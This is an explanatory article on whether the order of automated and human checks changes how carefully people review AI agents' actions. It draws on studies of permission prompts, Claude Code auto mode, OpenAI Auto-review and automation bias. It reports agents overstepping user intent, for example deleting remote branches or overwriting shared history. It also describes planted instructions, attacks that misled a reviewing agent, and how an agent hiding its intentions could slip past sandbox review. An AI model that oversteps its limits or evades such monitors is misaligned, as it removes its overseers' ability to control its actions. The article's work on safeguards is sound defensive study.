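# Does the order of automated and human checks change how carefully people review AI agents' actions?

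## How automated and human checks are combined, and why their order could matter

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Some of these actions do damage, so most agent products put a check before the action. A program, a person, or both in turn may do the checking. Factories, hospitals and airports paired machines with human inspectors long before AI agents existed. Anyone who combines the two has to choose which checks first, and consider whether people check more or less carefully after a machine has already checked. The choice matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects are impossible or very hard to undo.

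### From a tool call to a gate

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes the loop as starting when the model receives a goal and a list of tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, which gives a tool's name and parameters. The surrounding program executes the call, returns the result to the model, and repeats the process until the task ends. The model can only request an action, such as a deletion or payment, and the program can ask the user for permission before carrying it out.

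*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows where a check fits when an agent uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. A small program between the agent and the service reads each request and forwards it, holds it for the user, or blocks it. A check that can stop a request at that point is a gate, whether a machine or a person runs it.

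Dangerous requests often look like ordinary work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from Anthropic's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base), and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A list of forbidden commands does not settle such cases, because the same command would be fine if the user had meant it.

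Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems deployed as of April 2026 and found that 15 pause for a person's approval. Automated checks have spread since then. In August 2026, Anthropic made one the default for new sessions of its coding agent on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Wang and colleagues regard human and automated checks as complementary, with a model sorting out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests and a person making clear what they intend, which no model can be sure of. This still leaves open how the two checks should be combined.

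### Filter, escalation and backstop

In a filter, the machine's block is final, and a person reviews whatever the machine lets through. Email works this way when a mail server rejects known spam outright and the recipient judges the messages that arrive.

Escalation reverses this. The machine's approval is final, and a person decides only about what the machine flags. For example, a bank's computer approves most card payments without anyone looking, and asks the cardholder about the few that look like fraud.

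In a backstop, the person decides first and a machine checks that decision. For example, a driver pulls out, and the car brakes automatically if something is in the way.

Filtering and escalation are both forms of pre-screening, in which a machine check comes before the human one. This makes them easy to confuse, but they have nearly opposite effects on what the person sees. An instruction to put the machine first is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the machine's verdicts is final.

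Much of the advice to agent builders favours escalation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, and describes how OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and declines some high-risk ones. Designs that combine filtering and escalation are also common. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval gate" in which deny rules act as a filter, blocking some actions unconditionally, and allow rules then act as an escalation step, approving low-risk actions and leaving the remaining, doubtful ones to a person.

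### When order makes no difference

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Suppose also that the machine has a catch rate of 90%, meaning it stops 90% of the dangerous requests, and that it wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The person has a catch rate of 50% and, to simplify the arithmetic, never blocks a harmless request.

If the machine goes first, as a filter, it stops 90 of 100 dangerous requests, and the person stops 5 of the remaining 10. If the person goes first, with the machine as a backstop, the person stops 50, and the machine stops 45 of the remaining 50. Either way, 5 dangerous requests run, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 gives the same answer in any order.

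Multiplying the two checks' miss rates gives the wrong total if they tend to miss the same things, and there is good evidence that they do. In the test Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session, and the company ran its automated check on the same commands. The testers stopped 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the automated check blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. So 110 commands would have got past both checks, compared with about 100 if the misses were independent.

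Order still makes no difference as long as neither verdict depends on the other, because a command runs if both the automated check and the person would pass it. But the overlap affects how to interpret almost any study of people who review what an automated check has passed. A lower catch rate among these reviewers doesn't by itself show that they are less careful. A tester who stops 14% of all dangerous commands would stop 5% of the ones this check misses while paying just as much attention, because those are harder for people to catch too.

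Escalation lets a different number of dangerous requests run. The machine flags 189 requests for a person to review, of which 90 are dangerous and 99 are harmless. The other 10 dangerous requests run without anybody seeing them. If the person stops half of the 90, the other 45 also run, for a total of 55.

| Arrangement | Requests the person reviews | Dangerous ones among them | Prevalence | Dangerous requests that run | Harmless requests blocked |
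|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 9,811 | 10 | 0.1% | 5 | 99 |
| Escalation | 189 | 90 | 48% | 55 | 0 |
| Backstop | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 5 | 99 |

Prevalence here is the share of dangerous requests among those the reviewer sees. It differs almost 500-fold between a filter and an escalation built on the same machine.

The jump from 5 to 55 comes from the change in whose verdict is final. Under a filter or a backstop, a request needs two passes to run, while under escalation it needs only one. With the same machine, even a perfect reviewer under escalation would therefore do no better on safety than the worst possible reviewer behind a filter, who approves everything without reading. In either case, 10 dangerous requests would run.

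With escalation, a person reads 189 requests instead of 9,811 and can release the 99 harmless ones. Anthropic made the same tradeoff between two machine checks inside its automated gate. A quick check errs toward blocking, and a slower one re-examines only what the quick one flagged. Alone, the quick check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of real traffic and missed 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A second check that can only release flagged requests cannot catch dangerous ones that the first check missed, however accurate it is.

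### The cheapest order

Operations research has a rule for ordering tests to minimize the cost of testing. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem* (Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar) covers the factory version, in which an item must pass every test at final inspection, each test has its own cost, and testing stops at the first failure. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, states the general rule and credits it to a 1972 paper by Butterworth. Under this rule, testing starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of rejecting the item.

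Suppose check A takes an amount $c_A$ of time or money per item and rejects a share $q_A$ of items, and define $c_B$ and $q_B$ likewise for check B. Running A first takes $c_A + (1-q_A)\,c_B$ per item on average, because B only has to look at what A passed. Running B first takes $c_B + (1-q_B)\,c_A$. Running A first therefore takes less exactly when $c_A/q_A < c_B/q_B$.

Suppose a human review costs 100 units and a machine check costs 1 unit. The machine rejects 1.89% of the 10,000 requests, so it costs about 53 units per rejection. The person rejects 0.5%, which works out to 20,000 units per rejection. The machine therefore goes first, because its cost per rejection is far lower.

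When a request must pass both checks, putting the machine first saves little: it costs about 99 units per request, against about 101 with the person first. Nearly everything passes the machine, so the person still has to read nearly everything. The filter saves 189 reviews in 10,000 requests, or roughly half an hour at ten seconds a review. Escalation, where a single pass is enough, costs only about 3 units per request because hardly anything reaches the person. Ünlüyurt's rule for that case is to order the checks by cost divided by the chance of a pass, lowest first. This also puts the machine first, but here the saving is substantial. The cost argument for putting the machine first is therefore mostly an argument for letting its pass be final.

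The rule also assumes that each check's rejection rate stays the same whatever came before it. That is fair for a gauge on a factory bench but doubtful for a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, cites research in which the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time. Suppose that going second lowered the person's catch rate from 50% to 30%. Because of the missed catches, 7 dangerous requests would then run instead of 5, in exchange for the half hour saved. If the requests are deletions of customer data, saving half an hour would not come close to justifying the two extra deletions.

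### Automation bias

The best-known evidence that a machine changes how people check comes from aviation psychology. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

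On six events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions although the instruments in front of them showed otherwise. Skitka and colleagues call failing to act when the aid gives no prompt an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction an error of commission. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of output, instead of checking for oneself.

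Experience did not prevent people from relying too much on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes related trials in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. They had five other fire indicators to check, and they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on.

Still, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They did better where the aid was right and far worse where it gave no alert. That is a problem for a filter, because the dangerous requests that get through to the human reviewer are the ones the filter didn't flag.

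### Obeying an alarm and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when the warning sounds, from reliance on it, which means taking no precautions as long as the warning is silent. An earlier experiment, reported in Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, had already pointed to this distinction. Students searched for a visual signal with the help of a warning light, and they kept responding to the light even when it carried no information.

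The distinction between reliance and compliance fits these arrangements. Behind a filter, the person sees only requests that raised no alarm, so the danger is too much reliance. Under escalation, every request comes with an alarm, and the danger is too little compliance, since half the alarms are false and the person may start approving flagged requests without careful review. A person with a backstop has no verdict yet to comply with or rely on.

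Relying on the machine's silence makes some sense. In the worked example, the machine is right about 9,801 of the 9,811 requests it doesn't flag, so a reviewer who approved all of them unread would be wrong about one time in a thousand. But the reviewer is useful only for catching the other ten. Distrusting the machine doesn't seem to reduce this reliance much. The students in the flight experiment thought the aid announced only 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still relied on its silence.

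In a follow-up by Skitka with 96 one- and two-person crews, neither telling crews to verify the aid's directives nor adding a second crew member reduced errors of commission or omission. Teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, in which people miss events the aid doesn't flag. This is consistent with Alberdi et al. (2009), who argue that people miss events under a silent alerting system for several reasons, and that calling this "over-reliance" steers designers toward remedies, such as training, that address only some of those reasons.

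### Four routes from order to care

When both the automated check and the human reviewer can block a request, their order could affect safety only by changing the share of dangerous requests the reviewer catches. That share could depend on what the reviewer knows about the automated check's verdict, how common dangerous requests are among those they review, how many requests they review, and how responsible they feel.

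In pre-screening, it is hard for reviewers to avoid knowing the automated check's verdict. Even if the verdict isn't displayed, a reviewer who understands the system can infer it from having received the request. Knowing the verdict can cause anchoring, in which a judgement seen first shifts a later judgement towards it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with shoppers' opinions. Participants read an AI summary and other users' reviews of a product, in one order or the other. Their attitudes moved further in the summary's direction when it came first, but the position of the users' reviews made no difference. Rating a product is very different from approving a deletion, but the result is direct evidence that order can change how much a machine's opinion influences people. A backstop avoids this anchoring because the machine has not yet given a verdict when the person decides.

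The prevalence of dangerous requests favours escalation, because experiments on visual search have found that people miss more of the things they rarely see. In the worked example, only about one in a thousand requests that reach a reviewer behind the filter is dangerous. Volume also favours escalation, because people may pay less attention as they answer many similar requests, which is called approval fatigue. A reviewer behind a filter sees almost as many requests as one in a backstop arrangement (9,811 against 10,000). Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. These self-reports indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

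Felt responsibility is the least clear-cut of the four. People often put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing, and they may do the same when they share the task with a machine. In the flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling after the flights and could have been explaining their own errors. Similarly, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. Putting the automated check after the human one does not remove the problem, because a person who knows that a machine will check the decision afterwards also has a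 reason to relax.

Because the routes have conflicting effects, argument alone can't settle which arrangement makes people most careful. One small study by Yan compares arrangements directly for agents. People without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18, and another decided only on the 10 that a model escalated, which included all 7. The escalation group approved 46% of the out-of-bounds actions, while the group that saw everything approved 40%. Based on prevalence and volume, the escalation group should have been more careful, since 70% of the actions they saw were out of bounds, against 39% for the other group, and they had fewer prompts to answer.

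Yan did not test that difference, and 18 actions are too few to tire anyone. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, more than four in five people in each group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The groups approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet at almost the same rate, 35% when people saw every action and 36% under escalation.

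## Permission prompts in coding agents

Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests. Developers using coding agents may answer dozens or hundreds a day, so habit and fatigue have time to set in. At the start of 2026, a person decided on most risky requests in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each company has since released a second model that can make these decisions instead.

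### The human-only gate

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a text instruction to the operating system, and it can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk. The user reads the proposed command and approves or denies it, and no second model reviews it.

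In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval.

These rates don't measure attention. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves the other 99%. Plans also differ from commands, because rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a better one, while a shell command is usually a small step towards something the user already wants. The 39% figure shows that Claude Code's users are willing to say no, but not how many of the approved commands they should have refused.

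Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command that starts a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

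Developers also report approving actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often did this for at least one type of action. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this than the rest (61% versus 67%).

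Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, though the survey can't show whether the awareness or the lax reviewing came first. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

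In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which allowed multiple answers, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, inattention to routine prompts may do little harm, because people will pay more attention when a dangerous one appears.

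### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic's August 2026 study more or less tested whether the order of automated and human checks changes how carefully people review an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, and each saw one dangerous command. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. The dangerous command replaced only the text of a permission prompt, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

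The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated gate, a classifier model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also got worse as they went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If every tester had stayed at the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline might also be partly an artefact. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

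Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were paid to get through a coding session and had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to examine a prompt carefully than a developer about to delete a colleague's work. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, but they didn't know that the test was about the prompts.

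Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects, where users had something to lose. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database or worse, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions. The share was 2.4% in auto mode, where the classifier decides. But users chose their own mode, and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so some of the gap could come from different people doing different work.

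People catch a much larger share of threats when they are looking for them and the threats are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed a timed browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two thirds of them. The rarity of the threat probably explains part of Anthropic's lower figure of 13.6%, since people tend to miss what they seldom see.

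Some players scored high by refusing too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players refused a routine command that clears old build files. A developer who refused this many safe commands would soon turn the prompts off.

### Where people and the classifier miss the same commands

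Anthropic reports that the classifier in its study blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These counts show how many blocks each check would add to the other. The other cells were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
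| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the human check and the classifier, they would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The human check alone would stop 13.6% and the classifier alone 89.0%, so adding the human check to the classifier would stop six more commands.

If the errors had been unrelated, the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The actual rate was only slightly lower, but the overlap in errors is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 1,053 trials are treated as independent, unrelated errors would produce a gap as large as the one between the testers' 15% and 5% catch rates in about 1 in 200 studies.

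The 89.6% combined rate assumes that people review commands just as carefully when they know a classifier is also checking them. Anthropic tested the people and the classifier separately, and no tester knew that a classifier had passed the command or would check it later. Testers who did know might have paid even less attention, but with reviewers like these, that would barely have changed the result. If every tester reviewing after the classifier had approved everything without reading, the combined rate would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points, to the classifier's own 89.0%. The order of checks can do much harm only when the reviewer is good. A person who could catch half of the 116 commands that the classifier missed would add 58 catches, but could lose some or all of them by paying less attention.

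Real users might catch more of the classifier's misses than these testers did. Anthropic examined real cases in which an agent had gone too far and the classifier let it through. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the history of the shared code. Unlike the classifier, the user knows whether they meant that. The testers had little chance to use this kind of knowledge, because they were working on code that wasn't theirs, with commands chosen to be plainly dangerous.

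### Why the prompts are hard to judge

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell what a command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with how users reviewed requests contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request.

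Permission prompts show the text of a command, but its effect on the user's files may be far from obvious. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the resulting prompt contained a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future. A short, routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can be just as opaque, because it runs whatever code is in the script.

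People choose which mishaps to report in public, so we can't use the 290 reports to estimate how often prompts fail. But failures can do lasting damage. In the cases where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be undone.

In the browser game, people reacted to danger that was visible in the command itself, but many didn't look further. Players missed only 11.7% of the openly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk. The command they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although a log just above the prompt displayed the script, including the part that sent data to an outside server. Wauters reports a combined miss rate of 52.5% for three commands like this, whose text doesn't show what they do, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that steal data or run hostile code.

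A better permission prompt can help reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked fine on their own. In one scenario, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but several steps earlier the agent built the report from raw invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

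Each group of 20 volunteers used a different prompt. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests, and those who saw the exact details of the tool call approved 43%. When the prompt also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events, they approved 32.5%. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the third but linked them to explain that the agent had built this file from raw rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. That group approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from the added information. The improvement from the third prompt to the fourth is uncertain because the range of plausible differences includes zero.

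With the better prompts, the median decision time rose from 16 seconds for the short description to 33 seconds for the linked one, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. An extra 17 seconds matters little for one deletion, but it adds up to almost an hour over 200 requests.

This experiment also suggests that software could run before the human review without giving a verdict. It would trace where the file came from, and the prompt would state the effect, leaving the person to decide whether that broke the rule. The reviewer would then have no machine verdict to anchor on, but might still take the lack of a warning as reassurance. In a separate test, the tracing software that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

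| Test | What the reviewers saw | Dangerous share of requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts in a coding session | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Linked history and consequence | 50% | 76% |
| Yan | Plain description of all 18 actions | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | Command and log, under time pressure | About 34% | About 66% |

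The people and tasks differ too much for exact comparison. Still, Anthropic's figure is far below the others, and it is the only one from a setting where dangerous requests were rare, as they are in ordinary work. Among the other figures, catch rates don't rise with the share of dangerous requests. The table includes two of Hossain and colleagues' four prompts, and the catch rates for those two differ by 31 percentage points.

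### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's answer to the 93% approval rate was to hand most of the approving to a model. According to Anthropic, auto mode deals with a request in this order:

1. Fixed rules come first. Tools that only read or search run at once, and so do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.
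3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier's quick check and, if flagged, to its slower one.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the refusal goes back to the agent, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present to ask, it ends the process.

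The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and withholds tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

Auto mode is closest to escalation as defined here, because the classifier's approval is final. But in ordinary escalation a person decides on each flagged request, while in auto mode most flagged requests never reach anyone. The agent usually finds another way to do the task, though it may ask the user for permission. The classifier is never supposed to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

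Under the fifth step, the user gets a prompt after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Three in a row suggest that something is wrong, but 20 in a session may not, since at the 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks that Anthropic measured on real traffic, about 5,000 harmless actions would be enough to reach 20. The user has far fewer prompts to tire of, but may have been away for hours and lost track of what the agent was doing. Anthropic has published no figures on how carefully people answer these prompts.

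The classifier's miss rate depends on how obvious the danger is. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Yan cites an independent stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

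Since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users who want actions checked only by a human now have to choose that setting.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can change only certain files and normally has no network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without approval. To act outside it, Codex must request approval from the user, or from a separate agent if Auto-review is on.

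*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of 3.

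The reviewing agent approved about 99% of what it judged, more than the 97% that Anthropic regards as a sign of reflexive clicking. Yet it caught 90% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99% of attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. A reviewer with a high approval rate may therefore still be checking carefully, and only a test with known dangerous requests can show whether it is.

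According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the reviewing agent denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. Codex must then find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewing agent receives tool results and Codex's visible messages.

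A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent then checks the action again, taking the user's approval into account, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. This is a small backstop in a deployed product, since a machine checks the person's decision. It lacks one advantage of a true backstop because the user already knows that the machine denied the action the first time.

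### When the stakes are high

Both makers warn against relying too heavily on these checks. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that users personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

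Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review offers no guarantees, and that people and programs testing it with attacks found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also reviews an action only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. An agent hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or write a request that looks harmless.

Anthropic's advice to switch to Manual mode for important changes fits poorly with its own study, in which the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands and human testers caught 13.6%. Switching improves safety only if the user is much more careful than the testers were. That is plausible for someone who is changing their own live system, knows what they intended and has only a few prompts to answer, but nobody has measured it. Keeping the classifier on and adding a person would avoid this trade-off, but in auto mode the classifier reviews actions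 in place of the user, so users mostly have to choose between the two.

Some users decide whether to review an action themselves based on its type. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure and then checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode was released, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode became available.

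These are customer stories chosen by a vendor, and they include no catch rates. But an advantage of sorting actions by consequence is that reviewers have no machine verdict to rely on. If every deletion of live data goes to a person, that person can't tell from receiving a request whether a machine found it suspicious or safe.

People who choose to be asked don't necessarily check carefully, though. A third group of participants in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted about out-of-bounds actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But even counting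 the automatic blocks and approvals, 60% of the out-of-bounds actions in this group went ahead.

### The missing experiment on order

No published experiment appears to have tested the same agent actions with the automated check first and with the human check first. In Anthropic's study, people and a machine judged the same commands separately. Yan compared people who saw every action with people who saw only those a model had escalated, but no group reviewed actions after an automated filter or before an automated backstop. Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt but not the order of the checks.

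In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that the automated checks missed, and sometimes had one that made the checks visibly fail. Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail, but often missed the others while feeling confident in their judgement.

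This would be expected if people treat the lack of an automated warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. But defects that get past automated checks may also be harder for people to see, and the study can't separate the two explanations because every group worked with the checks. The same problem applies to the 116 commands that Anthropic's classifier missed.

A proper test would show the same dangerous commands to three groups of people. One group would know that a classifier had already passed the commands, another would know that a classifier would check them afterwards, and the third would not know of any classifier. The test would have to use commands that the classifier misses, because those are the only dangerous commands that reach a reviewer after filtering. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of such commands. To detect a fall from 5% to 3% by the usual statistical standards, with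 one dangerous command per person, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group.

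## Inspecting circuit boards after a robot has checked them

An experiment with circuit boards at the Technical University of Berlin comes close to the missing test. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) gave two groups the same defects to find and told only one group that a machine had already checked the boards. The researchers chose which defects the machine would miss, so these were no harder for people to see than the rest, unlike the commands that got past Anthropic's classifier.

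### A robot that missed five defects

The 42 students in the study searched pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Everyone saw the same 320 pictures, in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The pictures were blurry, and students used the mouse to move a small square that brought one patch at a time into focus. This let the software record how much of each board a student had uncovered and how long it took.

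One group of students worked after Panda, an industrial robot arm. They watched Panda hover over a tray of boards with a webcam, then saw red marks on their screens around the defects it had supposedly found. They had to add any defects Panda had missed and remove any wrong marks. The other group saw no marks and believed Panda was inspecting a different set of boards. Panda actually inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three blocks, but in the fourth they covered 19 defects and left out five.

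Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects (85%), and students working after the robot found 3.30 (66%). Students working after the robot therefore missed more than twice as large a share of the defects, 34% compared with 15%. Students working alone found about 80% of all the defects in the experiment, so the five were not unusually difficult.

Panda was still useful. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and a student who kept those marks and added 3.3 more would have found 98% of them. Reduced attention led to about one missed defect in 96, while working without the robot led to about 19. But the students' second check let through twice as many defects as it should have, which would matter if each one were an AI agent deleting a database.

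The arrangement resembles a filter, because the person mainly helps by catching what the machine missed. Unlike in a filter, the students also saw what the machine had caught and could overrule it.

### Looking without seeing

Both groups appeared to work equally hard. On average they uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of each board. They took about 19 seconds per picture in the first block and 11 seconds in the last two, with no significant difference between the groups. A factory that monitored its inspectors' time and coverage would therefore not have detected a problem. Afterwards, both groups said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

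Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch conclude that students working after the robot kept up their search routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They inferred this from the missed defects rather than measuring attention directly. The formal comparison of the area searched also left out the fourth block, the only one in which the robot missed anything. Average time per board doesn't show whether students spent longer on the marked spots and less time on the rest. Eye-tracking, which other researchers have used with radiologists, gives more detail, but the Berlin team avoided it so that students would feel less observed.

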